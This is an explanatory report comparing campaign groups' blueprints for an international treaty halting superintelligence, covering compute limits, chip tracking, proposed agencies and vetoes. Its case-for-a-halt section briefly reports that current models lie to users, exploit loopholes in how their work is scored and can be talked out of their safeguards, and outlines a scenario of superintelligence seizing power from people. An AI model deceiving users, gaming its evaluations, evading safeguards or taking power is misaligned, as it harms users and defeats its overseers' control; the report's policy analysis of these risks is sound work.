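# Campaign groups' draft plans for an international treaty halting superintelligence

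## What are these treaty plans, and who wrote them?

Since 2023, several campaign groups have called on governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Three of the groups have also published plans for an international treaty to do this. PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement, has a short proposal on its website that it revises from time to time. ControlAI, a British advocacy group, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a complete draft agreement in November 2025. In this report, a halt treaty is an international agreement that forbids building ASI, and the steps leading to it, until stated conditions are met. A blueprint is a campaign group's published plan for such a treaty.

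The groups set the limit on AI development at different points. MIRI defines ASI much as above. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its campaign site, defines it by power rather than skill, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause that begins much earlier, at the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. MIRI and ControlAI would also forbid work well short of ASI, because nobody knows in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system.

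### The case for a halt

The argument that ASI could kill everyone starts with how developers make AI models. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can explain with certainty why a model made a given choice, or set its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the report that contains MIRI's draft. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks. Despite their developers' best efforts, they lie to users and exploit loopholes in how their work is scored, and users can persuade them to ignore their safeguards.

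A system with the same defects that surpassed humans in every field could permanently take power from them. People might then die because the system acted to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of its pursuit of goals that did not include human survival. Developers could not learn from such a failure and try again. Scher and colleagues add that once AI can do AI research by itself, each generation could help build the next, and substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years. Some independent experts gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for when AI will be able to do this research by itself.

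In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's founder and its president, argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds ASI with anything like present methods. The treaty report by Scher and colleagues rests on a much weaker premise. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that no government would tolerate such odds from the nuclear industry. This premise is more useful for a treaty because a government can accept it without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. Misbehaviour in current models shows that today's training does not reliably produce obedient systems, but going from there to human extinction is an extrapolation, and Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend their view of how hard the problem is. They also cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents at leading AI conferences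 (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

A country that accepts the whole argument still gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These 2025 figures measure how long a lead would last, not the time left before ASI, because the distance from the present frontier to ASI is unknown. Whatever the exact figures, if an ASI built anywhere endangers people everywhere, a state that abstains runs much the same risk as before and also gives up the economic and military benefits. A company or government can therefore think the race is a terrible idea and still stay in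 it. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him.

PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately, starting with the United States. But two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that a unilateral pause is not a long-term solution.

Many experts dispute the risk, the remedy or both. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species; they think the forecasts overrate existing technology and underrate the complexity of the real world. Someone who rejects an imminent danger can still allow some chance of a later one. Others take the risk seriously but prefer a different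 remedy. Some want governments to license and regulate developers, or to pool the work in one international project. Some want the United States to race ahead while slowing its opponents. Merve Hickok, who heads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, complains that well-funded camps on both sides have polarised the field while the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. MIRI concedes that its own plan has considerable drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the arrangement would open some routes to authoritarian abuse.

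### The three organisations

**PauseAI** began in the Netherlands in 2023. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives February 2024 as the founding date of the Dutch foundation behind it. PauseAI has national groups or another organised presence in more than 15 countries. It marches, writes to politicians and holds events, and its largest protest drew 300 people in London. All this had cost less than $600,000 by the time da Rui and Fournes wrote, and they expected the remaining money to last until October 2026. They describe PauseAI's job as building a body of voters whom politicians can see and count, with most policy drafting left to groups such as ControlAI and MIRI. This division of labour partly explains why PauseAI's treaty proposal is so short. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from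 technology, recommended a $200,000 grant to it, according to the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

Andrea Miotti founded **ControlAI**, also in 2023, and runs it. Its staff brief legislators one by one, give the public tools for writing to their representatives, and pay video makers to cover the subject. One episode it sponsored of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million views, while the group's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and early 2026. ControlAI speaks only about extinction from ASI and avoids other complaints about AI, because it believes vague dislike produces half-measures. Its *About Us* page describes a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States, a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely and need not publish its donors' names. The group considers itself underfunded. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly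 budget* (2026), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour ask for that budget and say success would be unlikely even with it.

**MIRI** is by far the oldest of the three. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of AI, but within a few years he was worried about the result. MIRI then spent most of two decades on technical research into building such systems safely. It changed course around 2022. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) described its main work as raising an alarm through the book, public appearances, conversations with policymakers, and a technical governance team that works out how a halt might operate. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million to that year's fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder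 of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others accuse the AI safety movement of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. That accusation fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI's draft would end everyone's frontier training, including Anthropic's.

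### Training, chips and FLOP

All three blueprints work largely by limiting computation, so a few technical terms are unavoidable.

*Training* sets a model's weights. The developer runs vast amounts of data through the model on thousands of processors for weeks or months, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025.

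*AI chips* are processors that perform enormous numbers of such operations in parallel. The blueprints focus on them because anyone can copy software, whereas very few factories make advanced chips. MIRI uses NVIDIA's H100 as its unit, and one H100 has roughly three to ten times the capacity of most home computer hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. At its best, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip more than 300 years and 10,000 chips about twelve days, though it would take longer in practice because chips rarely work at full speed.

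*Post-training is* further training after the first large run, for example to make a model follow instructions or reason through problems. It can make a model much more capable with less computation than the first run, so MIRI's draft caps it at a tenth of the computation allowed for training in general.

*Inference* means running a model that has already been trained, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Producing one answer takes far less computation than training. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 750-word answer, which takes one H100 chip a fifth of a second. The computation in one 10²⁵ FLOP training run could produce some fifty billion such answers. The distinction matters politically because a treaty can forbid large training runs and still let people use the AI they already have. Inspectors must then tell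 training from inference when the same chips do both.

### From a slogan to a mechanism

Before a ban on superintelligence can become law, someone has to decide exactly what it forbids and how far short of superintelligence it begins. Someone also needs the power to interpret and change the rule, and there must be a way to decide when the halt is over. States will want to know who will inspect their rivals, what right of entry the inspectors will have, and what will happen to a government that cheats or never signs.

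The best-known recent demand leaves nearly all of this open. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The signature count on Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.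 *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary on the release, reported that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

No government could enforce the Statement as it stands. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so an inspector would need to know which present activities count as developing it. Nobody has the job of deciding whether the two conditions for lifting the ban have been met. The Statement also leaves open which scientists would have to agree and how many, whether public buy-in would take a referendum or an opinion poll, and whether the public in China would count as well as the public in the United States. The organisers wanted to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, not to draft law, and short wording helps people who agree on little else to sign the same text.

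The blueprints try to supply the missing mechanisms, and Scher and colleagues say theirs describes what the prohibition in the Statement could look like in practice. PauseAI's page started with the idea of a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign at a summit. PauseAI (2025) asked for a faster procedure that no single country could veto, and PauseAI (2026) named the proposed agency. MIRI first put a treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and its governance team then wrote the longer agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

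| Blueprint | Date and latest version | Author | Form | Length of halt | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Proposal | Versions of October 2024, February 2025 and April 2026 | PauseAI | Outline of measures on a web page | Until developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control; possibly for ever | AI Safety Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency |
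| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | ControlAI | Policy plan in three phases | At least 20 years | International AI Safety Commission |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | November 2025; proceedings version July 2026 | Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | Fifteen articles with commentary and precedents | Until ASI can be developed safely, potentially decades | Executive Council, at first the United States and China, with a technical body under it |

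None of the three plans has legal standing. Only states and the organisations they create can conclude treaties, and a treaty binds only those that consent to it. These texts come from private groups, although one of them may look like a treaty. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They offer it as an end goal and as something governments could use if that changes.

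## What does PauseAI's proposal ask governments to create?

PauseAI wants governments to set up one new institution, an international AI safety agency, and to let it decide which large AI models anyone may train or release. The rest of the proposal supports the agency with a treaty to found it, a list of ways to detect secret training, and a veto that groups of states could use against a finished system. The 2025 version, which did not yet include the veto, is under a thousand words long.

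PauseAI has changed its plan since first publishing it. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI expected world leaders to agree the treaty at a summit and wanted every member of the United Nations to sign it. In the version of 4 February 2025, it complained that AI safety summits had so far produced nothing legally binding, and called instead for a new, fast treaty-making process in which no single country would have a veto. The latest version, dated 5 April 2026, keeps the "Getting to a Treaty" section added in 2025, so PauseAI still appears to favour the faster process over a summit. It also names the agency, the AI Safety Agency (AISA), and describes the deployment veto, which neither earlier version did.

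### An agency that can say no

PauseAI models its proposed agency, AISA, on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons, and it can report violations to the UN Security Council. It leaves the licensing of reactors to national regulators, whereas AISA would handle both inspection and licensing. Developers would need AISA's approval before training any model above a certain size (PauseAI gives one billion weights as an example) and again before deploying a model. The agency would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

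The agency could approve training a general-purpose system above a second, much higher size limit only if someone could guarantee its safety. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would be exempt. PauseAI does not say what would count as a guarantee. The agency would have to decide before training began, but testers can examine a model only once it is at least partly trained, so with present methods the rule amounts to a ban. PauseAI accepts this, and says that developers should never train such systems if nobody finds a way to make them safe. Developers would also need approval to train models between the two limits, but the outline contains no standard for granting it.

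Deployment would require a different test. Independent experts would try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), and the agency could approve a model only if it had no dangerous capabilities. The list of such capabilities could grow over time. PauseAI rightly warns against relying on these evaluations alone, because a test finds only the dangers its designers thought to look for. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 veto, which is based on the premise that states might one day deploy a safe superhuman system. Such a system could almost certainly design a weapon or break into a computer network if it tried. A treaty would have to distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the first is reasonably easy to test.

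PauseAI's national branches describe different conditions for ending the halt. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, borrows the two conditions of the Statement on Superintelligence, broad scientific consensus and strong public approval. In PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, the British branch asks for "clear consensus" that developers can build frontier systems safely and that governments can govern them. An agency that rules on one application at a time could easily disagree with the scientific community or with voters.

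PauseAI lists nine methods for detecting secret training, without ranking them. Governments would track the sale and location of chips, inspect the factories that make them, and require chips to report on their own use. Energy records and financial intelligence may also reveal a secret site, because thousands of chips in one building use a lot of electricity and cost a lot of money. Inspectors would visit data centres and AI developers, and employees would have an incentive to report violations. PauseAI thinks all this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. It does not say whether inspectors could enter a site against a government's wishes, or who would pay and shelter a whistleblower. The second omission is serious because someone who exposes a secret state project may face prison for espionage, and a reward would be worth little to them without a safe country to live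 in.

PauseAI would also ban training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes people commit with their models, neither of which depends on the agency. It wants governments to consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving hardware, in case training dangerous models one day becomes cheap.

### The machinery in *Building the Pause Button*

PauseAI refers readers to *Building the Pause Button* for detail on how the chip supply could support global oversight. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, June 2025), a paper with that subtitle, has eight authors, including PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. It takes most of its mechanisms from earlier work by two MIRI researchers and arranges them into a system that follows a chip from the factory to its user.

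An international oversight body would first keep a register of the equipment and materials needed to make advanced chips, such as the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and audit their suppliers. Chip-producing countries would then agree on how many high-performance chips each could make, perhaps through a "Chip Producers Alliance", and license their factories accordingly. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this with the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. Manufacturers would report their output and sales to a global registry. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and a central record would list its owner, location and declared use.

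A "Global AI Oversight Council", which the G7, the OECD or the UN might convene, would oversee chip sales abroad. It would decide which chips need export approval and sort buyers into classes, while national agencies would issue the licences. Companies that rent out computing power would have to check the identity and plans of large customers, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that such duties can be enforced, since the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to meet them. Chips might also stop or slow down after a set amount of computation unless an authority renewed their licence, so that a regulator could halt a cluster after it was sold.

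The paper is much more specific about penalties than the campaign page. A company that broke the rules could be fined, lose its licence or its right to export, or be cut off from chipmaking tools and design software. In the worst cases, a cloud provider could face criminal prosecution. The threat to cut off supplies is probably the strongest of these, because no chipmaker can operate for long without its suppliers. The paper also proposes an expert panel to revise the limits as training methods improve. Regulators could act quickly on the panel's advice, much as the European Commission can update thresholds under the EU's AI Act without a full vote of parliament.

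The proposed institutions do not yet form a single design. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether the main oversight body would be a formal treaty organisation or a looser arrangement among the major chip-producing countries, and they accept that the body tracking individual chips might have no formal authority over states. The looser arrangement would conflict with PauseAI's own aims. One model for it is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls. Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and China is not a member. China is also missing from the paper's examples of quota-setting producers (the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). A suppliers' club of this kind could restrict China's access to chips but could not secure its agreement to a halt, which PauseAI calls crucial.

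The authors do not assume that the political will, institutions or technology already exist. They suggest the registry and customer checks could begin as voluntary schemes, and binding rules could follow.

### A veto over safe systems

The deployment veto would matter only after researchers had learned to build superhuman AI safely. Under the 2026 wording, a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could still block the deployment of such a system. The coalition could also object to details, including the system's instructions and the values its developers gave it.

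In *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Joseph Miller, who directs the British branch, wants the veto to give countries that expect to miss out on the benefits of AI a strong position from which to demand their share. It would also let a group of democracies stop an authoritarian government from using the system to oppress its own people, and press for a deployment that gives power to citizens everywhere.

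Miller sensibly argues that every major power gains from enforcing the halt while nobody can build superhuman AI safely. Once somebody can, that shared interest disappears, because whoever deploys first may gain an enormous advantage. Miller therefore proposes that AISA take control of any superhuman system before deployment and use it to enforce the agreement. This would make AISA very different from the IAEA, because it would hold the most powerful technology in existence. The proposal contains no court or assembly to restrain it. Using the system for enforcement would also be a kind of deployment, so it is unclear whether a coalition could veto that too.

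The veto's effect depends largely on how large a "sufficiently large" group must be, and on whether the treaty counts states, people or economic weight. If a small group could block deployment, rival blocs could veto each other's preferred systems indefinitely, and a temporary halt would become permanent by default. Requiring a very large group would deprive poor countries of the bargaining power that the veto is supposed to give them. Authoritarian governments could also use the veto to block the deployment that Miller hopes democracies would demand.

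### Can a treaty be fast, universal and free of vetoes?

PauseAI wants a group of states to be able to stop a deployment. In the 2025 wording, it sets four requirements for the treaty negotiations: the United States and China must take part, no single country may veto the treaty, the process must take less than the usual several years, and all countries must support it.

The second and fourth requirements conflict if they apply at the same time. No procedure can take away a country's right to refuse for itself, so freedom from vetoes can mean only that one country's refusal does not stop the others from going ahead. If the treaty also had to wait for every country, each would have a veto again.

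They become compatible if universal membership comes later. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent, and that ban followed this path. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it took effect in 1989, and every UN member had joined by 2009. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes for CFCs, and a country that stayed out for a few years gained little and did limited harm. If a country with enough chips stayed out of a halt treaty, it could build the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent.

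Nuclear arms control was slower. MIRI notes that separate negotiations produced the IAEA in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and, after nine years of talks, the START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 members, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, making it nearly universal. India and Pakistan never joined, and both built nuclear weapons.

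The aim in 2024 was for all UN members to sign. Even that would not have been enough, because Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is not a member.

A workable version of PauseAI's process would probably begin with the United States, China and the main chip-producing economies, and admit other countries later, so no small state could hold it up. The United States and China would each still have a veto in practice, since a halt would fail if either stayed out. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present. The United States tried to limit vetoes in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, its proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The plan would have prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to shield violators, and the Soviet Union would not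 accept that.

### From outline to treaty text

The table sets the 2025 outline, together with the veto of 2026, beside the fuller paper.

| Provision | PauseAI's outline | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Limits on model size and capability; no definition of deployment or of a safety guarantee | A working group would define which chips count |
| Voting | A "sufficiently large" coalition can block deployment; no rule for the agency's other decisions | An expert panel revises the limits; no voting rule |
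| Budget | None | Possible aid to countries with weak regulators |
| Penalties | No penalties for states that break the treaty | Many for companies; trade measures and sanctions against states |
| Exit | No clause | A discussion of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty; no clause |

The lack of voting rules is the most damaging gap, because the other provisions depend on them. Until the treaty settles who appoints the agency's leaders and how they decide, no government can estimate the chance that a rival will get approval for a training run while its own application fails. The next most damaging gap is the definition of deployment. If it covers only public release, a company could use a new model internally, including for AI research, without applying for the second approval.

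PauseAI deliberately leaves detailed policy to MIRI and others because it is not, in Miller's words, the group's "comparative advantage". *Zum KI-Gipfel-Appell*, on the German branch's website, presents MIRI's draft as one possible solution. PauseAI's leaders think public pressure is scarcer than drafts. Da Rui and Fournes recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but could not act without public support.

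The LessWrong essay *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* makes a broader case for leaving the details until later, arguing that states with a clear common goal can work out the rules as they negotiate and update them afterwards. It says the pandemic treaty proposed in 2021 turned out weak because its supporters had never agreed what it was for, while nuclear diplomacy did better because almost everyone wanted to avoid a nuclear war. However, it also describes the Baruch Plan, where the two sides shared an aim but disagreed about the means, and then went decades without an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay admits the world was lucky that nuclear arsenals grew slowly in the meantime. PauseAI can hardly count on similar luck, since it says there may not be time for an ordinary negotiation.

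PauseAI defers to MIRI, but MIRI's draft does not match PauseAI's own demands. The draft gives the leading role to a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, while PauseAI wants a large enough group of other countries to be able to overrule those two on deployment.

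## What institutions does A Narrow Path propose?

A Narrow Path, ControlAI's 2024 plan, would have national regulators license AI developers, an international commission check that the regulators do their work, and a joint laboratory carry out research too risky for private companies. PauseAI would instead have one agency rule on every large training run. ControlAI's three kinds of institution would be set up in stages, and the order causes some of the plan's difficulties.

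### Three phases

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, must prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions strong enough to keep the controls in place despite rogue developers and rivalry between states. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers lay the foundations for what ControlAI calls transformative AI, which falls short of superintelligence. It could automate a large share of human work but would remain a tool under human control.

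Miotti explained the sequence soon after publication in a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argued that everyone loses if a company builds superintelligence now, so the first job is to gain time. National limits would not last if each country suspected its rivals of pressing ahead, so governments must spend part of that time building a system they can all rely on. Phase 2 needs both the time and the system because its main task, developing a science of intelligence, is slow. Miotti wants this science to let engineers measure how capable an AI system is and predict what it can do before they build it. Nuclear power plant designers can show in advance that heavy rain will not make a plant explode, but AI developers cannot yet offer comparable evidence of safety.

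In the interview, Miotti does not say who would declare a phase complete. This matters most at the start of Phase 2, when governments will probably disagree about whether the international system is stable enough.

A more practical problem is that the rewards for cooperation come late. *Local detours on a narrow path* is an essay from a hackathon at which ControlAI and the research group Apart looked for weaknesses in the plan. It points out that ControlAI doesn't address the risk of a state defecting until Phase 1, once the treaty system is in place. The joint laboratory, one of the main inducements to cooperate, also comes in Phase 1. The United States and China would therefore have to accept the Phase 0 limits before they had much to gain from them. The essay recommends offering market access, roles in the laboratory and a share of future benefits from the start. ControlAI could adopt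 this without redesigning the rest of the plan.

### The national regulator

Most of Phase 0 is domestic law. Each country would create an AI regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making", as *Local detours* quotes the plan. The regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke licences, have teams fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

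ControlAI described an American version in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI policy. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) would turn the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, into an independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. A separate AI Safety Board of experts, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds for licences and could order a dangerous model shut down.

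The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers whose training run would exceed a set amount of computation (10²⁵ FLOP in the American version). Applicants must explain how they will manage the risks and how they would shut the system down.
- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres above a certain capacity. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
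- An application licence, for companies that build products on a licensed model. They must declare the purpose and the sector. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability.

Some prohibitions would apply however little computation a developer used. Nobody could build an AI that surpasses humans in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. Developers would also have to make a convincing case that a model's dangerous capabilities have known limits. ControlAI calls a system without such limits "unbounded". In the interview, Miotti gave AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, as an example of a bounded system, because it outputs only protein structures. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound a general system too, but says nobody has done it yet. If the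 regulator strictly required known limits, it would have to refuse most general-purpose models, even those far below the licence threshold.

Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the American regulator, as they partly fund the US Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI says this would align incentives and speed up decisions. Speed is an odd priority in a plan to hold development back, and an agency that depends on licence fees has some reason to keep granting licences.

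*A Narrow Path* would let a regulator call on the cloud provider or the developer to shut down a model in an emergency. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the plan said the company might hesitate because a shutdown would be expensive, and suggested letting the regulator shut the model down directly, with companies able to sue for damages if it did so needlessly. The commenter guessed that ControlAI means to do something like this later, through controls built into the chips.

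Phase 0 also includes a first international treaty, under which states would adopt the same prohibitions so that developers could not avoid them by moving abroad. The international inspectorate would not exist until Phase 1, so national regulators would enforce the treaty, and for some years each state would have to trust its rivals' regulators to do so honestly.

*Local detours* argues that the plan fits China worst on this point. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and the central government. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked the finance company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. Local officials cause a different problem because they are rewarded for growth. During an anti-pollution drive that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported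 emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A leading regional AI company could expect similar protection.

The essay allows that regulation in China could work. China's civil nuclear industry has a fairly good record, although both of its national supervisory bodies sit within Party-led ministries. The IAEA also inspects there under treaty. Other states may not need China's regulator to be independent of the Party if outsiders can check its work. In that case, the plan needs its international inspectors in Phase 0, when the limits begin.

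### The bodies of Phase 1

The inspectorate is the International AI Safety Commission, which Miotti models on the IAEA. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that it would track the world's stock of AI chips, make sure each country has a licensing system, check that countries enforce the common safety conditions, and help states monitor each other. Miotti wants states to sanction those that break the rules, but does not say whether the Commission could order sanctions or only report violations. Miotti did not give its membership, voting rule or budget in the interview, and they remain unconfirmed.

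GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would be a joint laboratory, which Miotti likens to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would do more advanced research than private companies could, under the kind of security that protects military secrets. Once it had shown a result to be safe, it would share it with the signatory countries. GUARD would therefore give governments a reason to join and an outlet for ambitions they might otherwise pursue alone.

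The third body is reportedly an international AI tribunal, but its name and powers are unconfirmed. When the podcast's host asked how the system would cope with weak enforcement of international law, Miotti pointed to the record of earlier arms-control agreements and did not mention a court.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a separate proposal, would create five bodies: a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory and a mechanism to settle disputes. ControlAI's Commission resembles the agency. Miotti's account describes nothing like the council, so it is unclear where governments would settle a political disagreement, such as whether to relax a limit.

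### MAGIC, the laboratory of 2023

GUARD descends from a more radical proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which called for a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Miotti was then at Conjecture, an AI company in London.

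Some proposals for AI regulation rely on testing a model after training, but Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this may be too late because a model may acquire dangerous abilities during training. Governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one. To intervene earlier, a supervisor must watch the training and be able to abort it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is possible only if all the work takes place in one closely controlled institution and is illegal everywhere else.

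MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best at the time, and redesign them so that people could understand how they work and predict their limits. They would move on to more capable models only after proving that these were safe. If they could not prove this, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would probably be narrow scientific tools, since another country can use a medical discovery at almost no extra cost, and any general-purpose systems would come later.

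MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for disclosing secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. The laboratory would need a neutral site, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

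*A Narrow Path* concedes that a single laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, so it allows for a network of fewer than ten. It also warns that some safety research is dangerous. A method that gets the same ability from a smaller opaque model could, if it leaked, make the largest existing models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before showing them even to researchers from member countries. Because open membership conflicts with secrecy, the paper proposes letting every country join the moratorium but admitting only a select group to the most advanced research.

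That answer makes the laboratory safer but gives most members a worse bargain, since they would give up advanced AI and receive only what the laboratory chose to release. The paper proposes no governing board, voting rule or budget through which they could influence that choice. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper on policy, promises "democratic oversight" through MAGIC and says that innovation could go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe and beneficial. Which leaders would make that judgment matters a great deal, because many governments are not democratic.

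### The draft treaty of 2023

A month after the MAGIC paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned much of the same scheme into a draft treaty of 14 articles, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Article | Main content |
|---|---|
| I | Definitions. Superintelligence means AI above human level in most or all domains, a slightly lower bar than this report's |
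| II | States ban systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of training compute, for civilian and military use alike, and ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. They regulate systems above a lower "Danger Threshold" and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council |
| III | The parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds |
| IV | Each state prepares and tests an emergency plan for halting a training run or withdrawing a model |
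| V | States declare where their large concentrations of AI chips are, and negotiate a protocol for independent inspection |
| VI | States negotiate an international agency for enforcement and research |
| VII | States work together on sharing the benefits of safe AI |
| VIII | A hotline between leaders, a reporting channel for developers, and protection for whistleblowers |
| IX | States negotiate to end or prevent an AI arms race |
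| X | An annual conference reviews how the treaty is working |
| XI | States may add national rules of their own |
| XII | States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice |
| XIII | The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification. A state may leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
| XIV | Six language versions are equally authentic |

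The prohibitions in Article II are firm, but most of the means of enforcing them, including inspections and the agency, depend on later negotiations in good faith, as does the end of the arms race. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it would also let a state that wanted the prestige of joining without inspectors negotiate for years. Until the agency existed, an accusation would go to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

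Under Article XIII, two ratifications are enough to bring the treaty into force, so any two countries could do it, even two with no AI industry. Ratification by two such countries would start the yearly conferences and give campaigners a legal text to rally around, but it would not stop any AI development.

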